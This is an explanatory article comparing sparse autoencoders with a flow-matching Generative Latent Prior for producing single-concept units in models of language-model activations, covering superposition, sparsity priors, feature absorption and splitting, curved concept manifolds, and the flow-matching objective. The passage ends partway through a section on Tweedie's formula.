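# Sparsity penalty or likelihood objective: which produces single-concept units in models of neural activations?

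## Activation models and the two training objectives

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer to predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Activations hold much of what the network under study, the *base network*, has computed about the text, but people cannot read them directly, so interpretability researchers often train a second network on them. They hope each unit of this *activation model* will stand for one concept, such as baseball or a contradiction between two sentences. A unit that responds to one concept and little else is *monosemantic*.

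Since about 2023, the standard activation model has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs each activation from a small number of active units chosen from a very large set. Researchers limit the number of active units because they expect this to separate concepts into different units. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, removed this limit. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, the type of model used in image generators, and is trained only to fit the distribution of activations. Its units still matched individual concepts better than the SAE's did, although SAEs are designed for this purpose. When Luo and colleagues picked the best unit for each of 113 concepts in the smaller of their two language models, the GLP's units averaged 0.84 and the SAE's 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.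 Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, also found that GLP units did better than SAE units on discrete biological concepts.

The two methods differ in much more than the sparsity rule, so we can't conclude that sparsity was never what helped.

### Activations and superposition

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, a vector called the *residual stream*. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The GLP work uses two Llama models as base networks. The residual stream has 2,048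 numbers per token in Llama1B, which has roughly one billion parameters, and 4,096 in Llama8B, which has roughly eight billion.

There is little reason to expect any one of those numbers to mean something by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the argument for word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer: apply a random invertible linear map to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and the network computes exactly what it did before with completely different coordinates. The inside of an MLP is another matter. There the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which makes those particular coordinates special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and keep the word "neuron" for its directions. (Practice is a little messier than the theory. An Anthropic study, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer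 Residual Stream*, starts from the finding that residual-stream coordinates do carry some special significance, and provisionally blames the Adam optimizer, which normalizes each dimension separately during training.)

A privileged basis makes neurons a natural place to look for concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that concepts line up with neurons, and often they don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

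The leading explanation is *superposition*: a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen with a network small enough to analyse. They squeezed a vector $x$ of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and tried to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Take five features and two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a perpendicular axis each and drops the other three. When the features are mostly zero, it stores more than two. In larger versions of the experiment the extra features at first went in as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and more elaborate arrangements appeared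 as the features became rarer.

Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes several others look faintly active. This interference does little harm when features are rare, since they are seldom active together, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU filters out much of what remains. With a linear output in place of the ReLU, superposition did not appear at any level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from these results because their models are tiny and their data artificial.

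If real language models do the same, no choice of 2,048 axes in a 2,048-dimensional layer can give every concept its own axis. An activation model then needs more units than the layer has dimensions, and a way to decide which units to switch on.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into a code $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$:

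$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. (Many papers say "feature". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it keeps the learned directions apart from the concepts that researchers hope they match.) The decoder is linear:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

So each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training minimizes

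$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so any latent activity increases the loss.

The sparsity penalty favors one code among those that reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose three unit-length directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so that they sum to zero. An activation equal to the first direction has the obvious code (1, 0, 0), but (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) also reconstructs it perfectly, as does (1 + c, c, c) for any positive c. These codes all have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the obvious code and larger for the others. Bricken and colleagues describe the general problem as recovering a high-dimensional vector from a low-dimensional projection of it, which is infeasible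 unless the high-dimensional vector is sparse. They assume sparsity partly because the known examples of concepts in language models seem rare, and partly because superposition only works when concepts are rare.

The codes can be very wide. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Their loss multiplies each latent in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the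 columns to match.

The penalty also shrinks the active latent. In the same three-direction example, the loss-minimizing value is $1 - \lambda/2$, slightly less than the correct value of 1, because reducing the latent slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues cite this shrinkage as one reason to replace the penalty with a *top-k* rule, which computes all the latents, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 this way. A third variant, JumpReLU, which Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total size.

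JumpReLU and top-k SAEs are both still in common use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and top-k SAEs for Qwen and Llama. Both types are built on the assumption that few latents are active on any one input, whether the loss or the architecture imposes the limit. This assumption is the *sparsity prior*. The term "prior" fits because the penalty can also be interpreted as a probability model of the code.

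### Flow matching

The alternative is to model the activations directly. A *likelihood objective* trains an activation model to give high probability to the vectors that the base network produces. Calculating the exact probability with a large neural network usually takes a lot of compute, so as a substitute, diffusion methods add noise to real data and train a network to remove it. The GLP uses flow matching, a version of this approach that is simple enough to write out in full.

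1. Take a real activation $z_0$, rescaled to zero mean and unit variance.
2. Draw a vector $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise and a number $t$ between 0 and 1.
3. Mix them: $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$. At $t=0$ this is the clean activation and at $t=1$ it is pure noise.
4. Compute the velocity $u = \epsilon - z_0$, the rate at which $z_t$ changes as $t$ grows.
5. Show the network $z_t$ and $t$ only, and train it to predict $u$.

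Hinjos and Urcelay write the resulting loss as a single expectation, which in the present notation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \hat{u}_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\big\rVert^2 .$$

In one dimension, suppose the activation is 2, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is 1.25 and the velocity is −3. If a network predicts −3 from 1.25, stepping back from $t=0.25$ to $t=0$ gives 1.25 + 0.25 × 3 = 2, the original activation.

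In general no network can do this perfectly, because many pairs of activation and noise lead to the same mixture. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average velocity over all those pairs, weighted by how probable each pair is. To get that average right, a network must learn which activations are common, which are rare and which never occur. Even the best prediction leaves some error, so the lowest possible loss is above zero. Luo and colleagues estimate this minimum at 0.52 for Llama1B, and find that each 60-fold increase in training compute halves the gap between the model's loss and the minimum.

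Once it has trained, the network can generate activations from nothing. Start from pure noise at $t=1$, predict the velocity, take a small step to an earlier time $t'$ using

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat{u}\,(t'-t),$$

and repeat until $t=0$.

### The Generative Latent Prior and its units

Flow matching does not require a particular network architecture. Luo and colleagues used a stack of MLP blocks copied from the design of Llama 3, each of which adds its output to a running vector, as the layers of a language model do. The only addition specific to diffusion is that $t$ rescales the inputs to each block's gate, which gives the block information about how noisy its input is. The GLP processes one token's activation at a time, as an SAE does, so it needs no attention layers.

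The GLP also has no narrow layer. Its running vector is twice as wide as the activation, and the hidden layer inside each block is twice as wide as the running vector. In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found that this width was critical to the quality of the generated activations. However, they note that the injected noise works as a kind of information bottleneck, comparable to the sparse code of an SAE, because the GLP has to fill in whatever the noise destroyed. The noise limits how much information about an activation reaches the GLP, while an SAE limits how many units can carry that information.

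Luo and colleagues trained the GLPs on ordinary SAE data, one billion residual-stream activations collected from the middle layer of the base network as it processed web documents from the FineWeb corpus. They used every token position except the marker at the start of each document, and went through the data once. For Llama1B they trained GLPs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, ranging from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. For Llama8B they trained one, with 6 blocks and 3.4 billion parameters. The longest run took 5.6 days on a single GPU.

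The GLP only approximates the distribution of real activations. The fit is good for Llama1B and fairly loose for Llama8B. Luo and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For Llama1B, activations that the largest GLP generated from pure noise were at a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99, even though they start from real activations. For Llama8B, the GLP scored 5.93 and the SAE 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two real samples.

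Neither training nor generation requires anybody to look inside the GLP. To get interpretable units out of it, Luo and colleagues read the hidden layer of each block at the point where the gate acts. They call these hidden units *meta-neurons*. The value of meta-neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}\big((w_i^1)^{T} z\big)\cdot (w_i^2)^{T} z, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $z$ is the vector that enters the block's hidden layer, and $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are two learned weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth cousin of ReLU: close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $a$ for large positive ones. The projection onto $w_i^1$ therefore acts as a gate, and the projection onto $w_i^2$ supplies the amount that passes through it. Reading the meta-neurons for a given activation takes a single forward pass. Luo and colleagues first mix in some noise, because the GLP only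 ever saw noisy inputs in training, and use $t=0.1$ when they compare it with SAEs.

An SAE latent is a thresholded linear function of the activation and is exactly zero most of the time, whereas a meta-neuron is a product of two projections, so doubling both projections roughly quadruples its value when the gate is well open. A meta-neuron can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so it has no clear "off" state. In every block after the bottom one, it also depends on all the nonlinear processing below it.

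The two objectives also differ in whether they constrain the units directly. SAE training constrains the latents through either a penalty or the top-k rule. The flow-matching loss has no term for the meta-neurons, which affect it only through the velocity the model outputs. The gate acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. That is a good reason to read the units there, but it doesn't explain why a concept should be concentrated in one meta-neuron instead of spread over fifty.

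### Three explanations of the result

The SAE and the GLP that Luo and colleagues compared on Llama1B differ in at least the following ways.

| | SAE | GLP |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | the activation itself | the velocity, from a noised activation |
| Limit on active units | top-k | none |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 24 |
| Form of a unit | thresholded linear projection | product of a gate and a projection |
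| Number of units | 16,384 | 196,608 |
| Parameters | 0.1 billion | 3.3 billion |

The GLP has more parameters than the language model it describes. The number of units probably doesn't explain the result by itself, since on Llama8B the SAE had more units than the GLP (131,072 against 98,304) and still did worse. Every other difference in the table could matter, and people can reasonably defend three different claims about the result.

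SAEs were motivated by the view that sparsity is what separates concepts. Anyone who holds this view has to explain the GLP's scores some other way. The SAEs in the comparison may have been poor ones, or the test may measure the wrong thing, since a unit can predict baseball very well while also responding to many other things.

The claim also needs more careful wording than it usually gets, because sparsity did not always produce single-concept units when its advocates tried it. Before they settled on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues trained language models whose own activations were sparse, in the extreme case with a single active neuron, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They attribute this to the next-token prediction loss. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for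 only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron. They argue that squared error, which SAEs are trained on, need not favor mixing. They therefore defend sparsity when it is combined with a reconstruction loss and applied to the activations of a trained network. The flow-matching loss is also a squared error, though of a different quantity, so this argument gives no particular reason to expect either mixed or pure meta-neurons.

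Luo and colleagues lean towards the view that modelling the distribution is what separates concepts. They argue that methods like SAEs build in assumptions about structure that may be wrong, while a generative model finds the structure that is there. As the diffusion loss falls, single meta-neurons get better at predicting concepts, and this improvement had not levelled off at the largest scale they tried. They suggest that a GLP represents concepts because it has to identify them in a noisy activation in order to restore that activation. That seems right, but it explains why the information would be somewhere in the network, not why it would be in single units. The trend is also ambiguous, because the GLPs with lower loss generally had more parameters or more training.

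**Neither the sparsity penalty nor the likelihood objective matters much, and width, depth and nonlinearity produce the single-concept units.** Luo and colleagues describe their experiment as a comparison of shallow linear encoders with deep nonlinear ones. A deep network can compute a concept that no single linear projection of the activation picks out, and it has many gated units, one of which might happen to represent that concept. The best evidence for this claim comes from networks that were not trained as activation models. Llama's own MLP neurons beat the SAE latents in the same test, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for a model's computations as SAE latents are. A defender of the distributional claim can reply that language models also train on a likelihood objective, over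 text instead of activations, so their neurons are not clean examples of what happens without one.

The three claims can each be partly true, but they predict different results for experiments that change one row of the table at a time. If sparsity separates concepts, adding a sparsity penalty to the hidden layers of a GLP, with nothing else changed, should make its units purer. A second experiment would train the same deep stack to reconstruct clean activations instead of predicting velocities. The units should become less pure if modeling the distribution matters, and should change very little if depth and gating separate the concepts.

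## What a sparsity prior determines, and how it misleads

The SAE loss looks like a practical compromise between accuracy and sparsity, but it is also the formula for a simple probability model of activations. In this model, each latent takes a random value from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly long tails. The decoder then turns the latents into an activation, and Gaussian noise moves every coordinate slightly. Writing $D$ for the decoder matrix, which researchers often call the *dictionary*, and leaving out the bias,

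$$p(z) \propto \prod_i e^{-|z_i|/b}, \qquad x = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The joint density of an activation and its code is the density of the code times the density of the noise. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x,z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{b}\lVert z\rVert_1 + \text{constant}.$$

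Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$. The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, and the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) comes from the Laplace prior. SAE latents can't be negative, so their prior is only the positive half of the Laplace distribution, which gives the same penalty.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, credit this reading to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who developed *sparse coding* in the 1990s. Their algorithm had only natural images and a preference for sparse codes, yet it learned small oriented patterns like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026, *Structuring Sparsity*). Sparse coding searches for the best code separately for every input, whereas an SAE trains an encoder to produce the code in one pass. This takes much less computation,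 although Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, note that the encoder may return a worse code than the search would.

Changing the prior changes the penalty. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a factor to the prior for whether each dictionary entry is in use, which gives the loss a third term that penalizes the largest value each entry takes across the data set. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) starts from a prior that puts some probability on a latent being exactly zero. Finding the best code under this prior would require searching every combination of active latents, and the top-k rule replaces this search by fixing the number of active latents.

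Independent component analysis (ICA) is the special case with as many latents as dimensions and no noise. Each activation then has exactly one code, $z = D^{-1}x$, and the likelihood is easy to write down:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(z_i) - \log\lvert\det D\rvert .$$

With a Laplace prior, the sum equals the negative L1 penalty, up to constants. The determinant prevents training from enlarging $D$ to shrink the code to zero. In this case, maximizing the exact likelihood of the data means minimizing a sparsity penalty, so sparsity and likelihood are not strict opposites.

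They come apart when there are more latents than dimensions. Many codes can then produce the same activation, and the likelihood of the activation adds up all of them:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

SAE training scores only one code per activation, so researchers have to control the length of the decoder columns separately. A true likelihood would make this unnecessary, because longer columns would predict activations more spread out than the real ones. But an SAE and a GLP differ more in their assumptions. The SAE assumes a linear decoder and independent latents that are mostly near zero, while the GLP assumes very little about how activations arise.

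### How the penalty chooses axes

Squared error does not determine the code's axes, because if we rotate the code and rotate the dictionary to compensate, the reconstruction stays the same. A Gaussian prior on the code does not determine them either, because it penalizes the sum of squares, which rotation does not change.

The L1 penalty changes when a code is rotated. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707), which raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.414 but leaves the ordinary length (the L2 norm) at 1. If activations usually contain one concept at a time, axes aligned with the concepts give the lowest average penalty. The penalty then favors representing each concept in one unit over spreading it across several, and the flow-matching loss does not obviously do this.

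The argument depends on the concepts mostly appearing apart. When both are present, the aligned code is (1, 1), with a penalty of 2, and the same rotation turns it into a code with a single nonzero entry, with a penalty of 1.414. Suppose two perpendicular concepts of equal strength appear together in a share $q$ of the tokens where either appears, and allow negative latents for simplicity. The average penalty is then $1 + q$ on the aligned axes, while on the rotated axes it is 1.414 for any $q$. So the penalty is lower on the correct axes only when $q$ is below about 0.41.

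Extra latents do not remove the problem. An SAE with a spare latent can keep the two correct directions and add a third halfway between them. When both concepts are present, it uses only the third latent, with an L1 penalty of 1.414 instead of 2. This lowers the average penalty for any $q$ above zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the L1 penalty as competition for a limited budget of total activity. A latent for a combination of concepts uses less of that budget than a separate latent for each concept.

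### When recovery is guaranteed

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which sparsity does identify the true directions. The data must really be sparse sums of fixed directions, few directions may be active at once, and no two directions may be too similar. The usual measure of similarity is the *coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. A classical result of Donoho and Elad (2003) implies that, for a known dictionary, no other code with $k$ or fewer active latents gives the same activation if

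$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the same condition in a theorem about SAEs.

This condition is demanding. The SAE that Luo and colleagues compared with the GLP on Llama1B has 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions. By the Welch bound, any such set of directions has a coherence of at least 0.0207, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active latents. Recovery may still happen with more, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

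In practice the dictionary is unknown too, which makes the problem harder. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) summarizes the results for this case. Spielman and colleagues (2012) gave an efficient algorithm that recovers the dictionary exactly when it has as many directions as dimensions. For larger dictionaries, Wu and Yu (2018) showed that the correct one is identifiable locally, meaning among dictionaries close to it, as long as the number of active latents is at most on the order of $1/\mu^2$. This is a much weaker requirement, but the result doesn't show that training will get close to the correct dictionary.

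Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that an SAE training method recovers the underlying features, and believe this is the first such proof (*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, 2025). The proof assumes that the data are sparse, nonnegative mixtures of features, with more features than dimensions. It applies to their own algorithm, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent fires, and not to training with an L1 penalty or a top-k rule.

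Nobody knows how closely a language model's activations fit these assumptions. Most documented SAE failures come from specific violations of them, though shrinkage happens even when the assumptions hold.

### Shrinkage and splitting

Chen and colleagues trace the shrinkage of active latents to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1-penalized regression. Shrinkage is probably a minor problem for the purity of units. Subtracting a constant from a unit's activations doesn't change which examples score highest, so a single-unit probe loses only the weakly activating examples that the penalty sets to zero. Top-k SAEs don't shrink their latents, but they can lose weakly activating examples too.

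Splitting matters more. As an SAE gets wider, one general latent often gives way to several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "math". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this by testing whether a token starts with a given letter, a task with known right answers. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. The arithmetic above suggests why. If "starts with L" and "uppercase" are perpendicular directions, the penalty on an uppercase L is 2 with separate latents and 1.414 with one latent for the combination. In the SAEs they examined, splitting was more common when fewer latents were active.

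Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as necessarily bad, since both latents are easy to understand. That seems right for a person reading the latents, but splitting will lower the SAE's score on a test that allows only one unit per concept. In cases like the letter L, they found that a classifier using both latents had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) 0.05 to 0.1 higher than one using only the better latent.

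### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts always occur together and at the same strength, one merged latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones. But no method that uses only activations could separate the concepts, with or without a sparsity penalty, because neither ever occurs without the other.

The data do contain the information needed to separate concepts that often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that separating them can increase error at a given sparsity, using a toy model with perpendicular concepts of equal strength. When every latent stands for one concept, each concept that the SAE represents uses one active latent and removes one unit of squared error. The average error plus the average number of active latents therefore equals the average number of concepts present.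 If three concepts are present on average and the SAE may use an average of two active latents, a single-concept SAE has an average error of at least 1. An SAE with a mixed latent that covers a common pair can have an error below 1.

During training on data with four concepts, an SAE with three latents, two active at a time, started with directions close to single concepts. These directions rotated into mixtures of concepts as reconstruction improved. So better reconstruction at the same sparsity, which is how researchers usually compare SAEs, can mean less pure units.

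### The wrong number of active latents

Every SAE has a setting that controls L0, the average number of active latents, either directly ($k$) or indirectly ($\lambda$). Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that it has a correct value, at least in artificial data, and that setting it even slightly wrong makes latents mix concepts.

They built activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the correlated feature. When they made the correlation negative,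 the latents picked up a negative component instead.

A larger version had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so the loss was much lower for the wrong directions. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, and lowering L0 to the right value during training repaired the rest. Raising L0 did not fully repair an SAE that had started too low.

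Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best L0 for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at around 200, judging by how well small sets of latents predict concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. This is good evidence that some SAEs in use are too sparse, but the exact number is uncertain. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2b and 50 to 100 in the later ones. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were firing too often and others not often enough, so a real model may have no single correct L0.

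The right number of active concepts probably varies between tokens too. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions language model activations occupy at each position in a text, and the estimate rose steadily with position. A standard SAE assumes that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at every position. It also treats the codes of neighboring tokens as independent, because its loss adds up one term per token. But Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation.

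Work on vision models suggests that this independence assumption can hurt. Mencattini and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty but added terms that link the codes of neighboring image patches, and recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The assumption can't explain why the GLP does better than the SAE, though, since the GLP also processes one token at a time.

### Absorption

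In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general concept stops firing on some examples because a more specific latent fires in its place. For example, suppose $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular unit vectors, where $g$ represents a general concept, such as "starts with S", and $s$ represents a specific one that implies it, such as the word "short". The activation is $g$ for other S-words and $g + s$ for "short". The SAE can learn one latent for each direction, or it can replace the column for $s$ with the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly.

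| Activation | Separate latents | L1 cost | Merged latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ (another S-word) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $g+s$ ("short") | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.414) | 1.414 |

The merged version never has a higher penalty than the separate version, and its penalty is lower whenever "short" appears. The proof by Chanin and colleagues allows the merged column to be longer than 1, which reduces the penalty on "short" to 1. Training a top-k SAE similarly favors the merged version, because it uses one active latent where the separate version uses two.

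Gradient descent can also move from the correct solution to the absorbed one without crossing a barrier. If the specific latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction, the penalty on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which decreases continuously from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

The specific latent still fires only on "short", so its firing pattern looks pure, but its column adds both concepts to the reconstruction. The general latent has the right column but fails to fire on a seemingly arbitrary set of S-words. A researcher who looks only at its strongest examples will never notice these exceptions.

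Chanin and colleagues found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE. A latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but stayed off for "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction was about a fifth the size of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly. Removing that component from the "short" latent removed most of its effect on the model's spelling answer, so the base network was getting the first letter from that component. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. They doubt that tuning width or sparsity can eliminate it.

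The toy experiments isolate the cause fairly well. With four independent features, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, those two showed absorption and the other two were unaffected. A weaker form appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The flow-matching loss doesn't penalize active units, so it doesn't reward absorption, but this alone doesn't guarantee that a meta-neuron will cover a whole concept.

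### Curved concepts

All these arguments assume that a concept is a single direction, present to some degree or absent. Some concepts don't fit this description. The activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for colors lie on a curved surface with directions for hue and lightness. Researchers call such shapes *manifolds*. Bhalla and colleagues found several in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that they affect its output. When they moved an activation from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

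A circle needs only two dimensions, but an L1 penalty encourages an SAE to use many more latents to represent it. On a unit circle with four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, the penalty for a point halfway between two of them is 1.414. With 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart, the penalty is at most 1.004 for any point. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the penalty always favors adding another direction. A limit on the number of active latents can have a similar effect. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is no higher than the dimension of the manifold and the reconstruction is accurate, some nearby points must use different sets of latents.

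Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent these shapes. They trained five types of SAE, including L1, JumpReLU and top-k, on 500 million tokens of Llama 3.1 8B activations, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, whereas a compact representation would have needed only a handful of latents. They call this *dilution*, meaning that many partly redundant latents each cover a region of the shape. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, most SAEs learned some latents that fire every ten years, for a particular last digit, and others that carry information about the decade.

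The SAEs still reconstruct the activations well, so dilution doesn't destroy information. Its effect on a single-unit probe depends on which concept is probed. One latent may predict "Wednesday" very well even if no latent covers "a day of the week". Dilution may also explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle and the loss doesn't favor any of them.

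### Sparsity over blocks of latents

Fel and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Bhalla's, conclude that sparsity should apply to groups of latents rather than to individual latents. Their *block-sparse featurizers* divide the latents into small groups and limit how many groups are active, but let the latents inside an active group take any values. Researchers used a similar idea before SAEs, when independent subspace analysis, a relative of ICA, learned groups of directions from natural images about 25 years ago.

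The same kind of derivation that gave the L1 penalty supports the block version. Suppose each block is entirely zero with probability $1-\pi$, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly over a ball. With Gaussian noise, the best code minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}).$$

Each active block adds a fixed penalty, regardless of the position within the block. A single two-dimensional block can therefore represent a circle, and splitting the circle into pieces would not reduce the penalty.

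On synthetic sums of known manifolds, a single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of its shape across the three versions of the method, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. This shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but it is a fairly weak test because the data were generated from that assumption. The results on real networks are more informative. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four latents described the activations in fewer bits than single latents did, and blocks allowed 16 dimensions used only about three on average. A single block also detected ImageNet classes better than a single SAE latent at every sparsity level tested. In InceptionV1, an older vision network, one block covered every orientation of a curve, where earlier studies had found separate neurons and SAE latents for different angles.

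All of this evidence comes from images, while the dilution result comes from a language model, so it is unclear how much blocks would help with text. Blocks also change what counts as a unit. The length of a block's code is a single number that can serve as a single-unit probe for whether a concept is present. Rotating the code within a block doesn't change the penalty, so the penalty no longer determines the axes there. Fel and colleagues choose the axes afterwards with principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them.

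## What fitting the full distribution determines, and what it leaves open

Fel and colleagues had to choose the axes inside each block after training because their penalty did not determine them. The flow-matching loss has no penalty on hidden units, so it may not determine any axes.

What it does determine is a function: the average of $\epsilon - z_0$ over every pair of noise and activation that could have produced the mixture $z$ at noise level $t$. In any such pair the noise equals $(z-(1-t)z_0)/t$, and substituting this gives

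$$u^*(z,t) = \frac{z - \mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t = z]}{t}.$$

Predicting the velocity is therefore the same task as estimating the clean activation. *Analysis of Learning a Flow-based Generative Model from Limited Sample Complexity* (Cui, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) gives the same relation for a family of noise schedules.

The clean estimate in turn determines the density. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, write the link, usually called Tweedie's formula, for a clean vector $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

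$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma] = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma).$$

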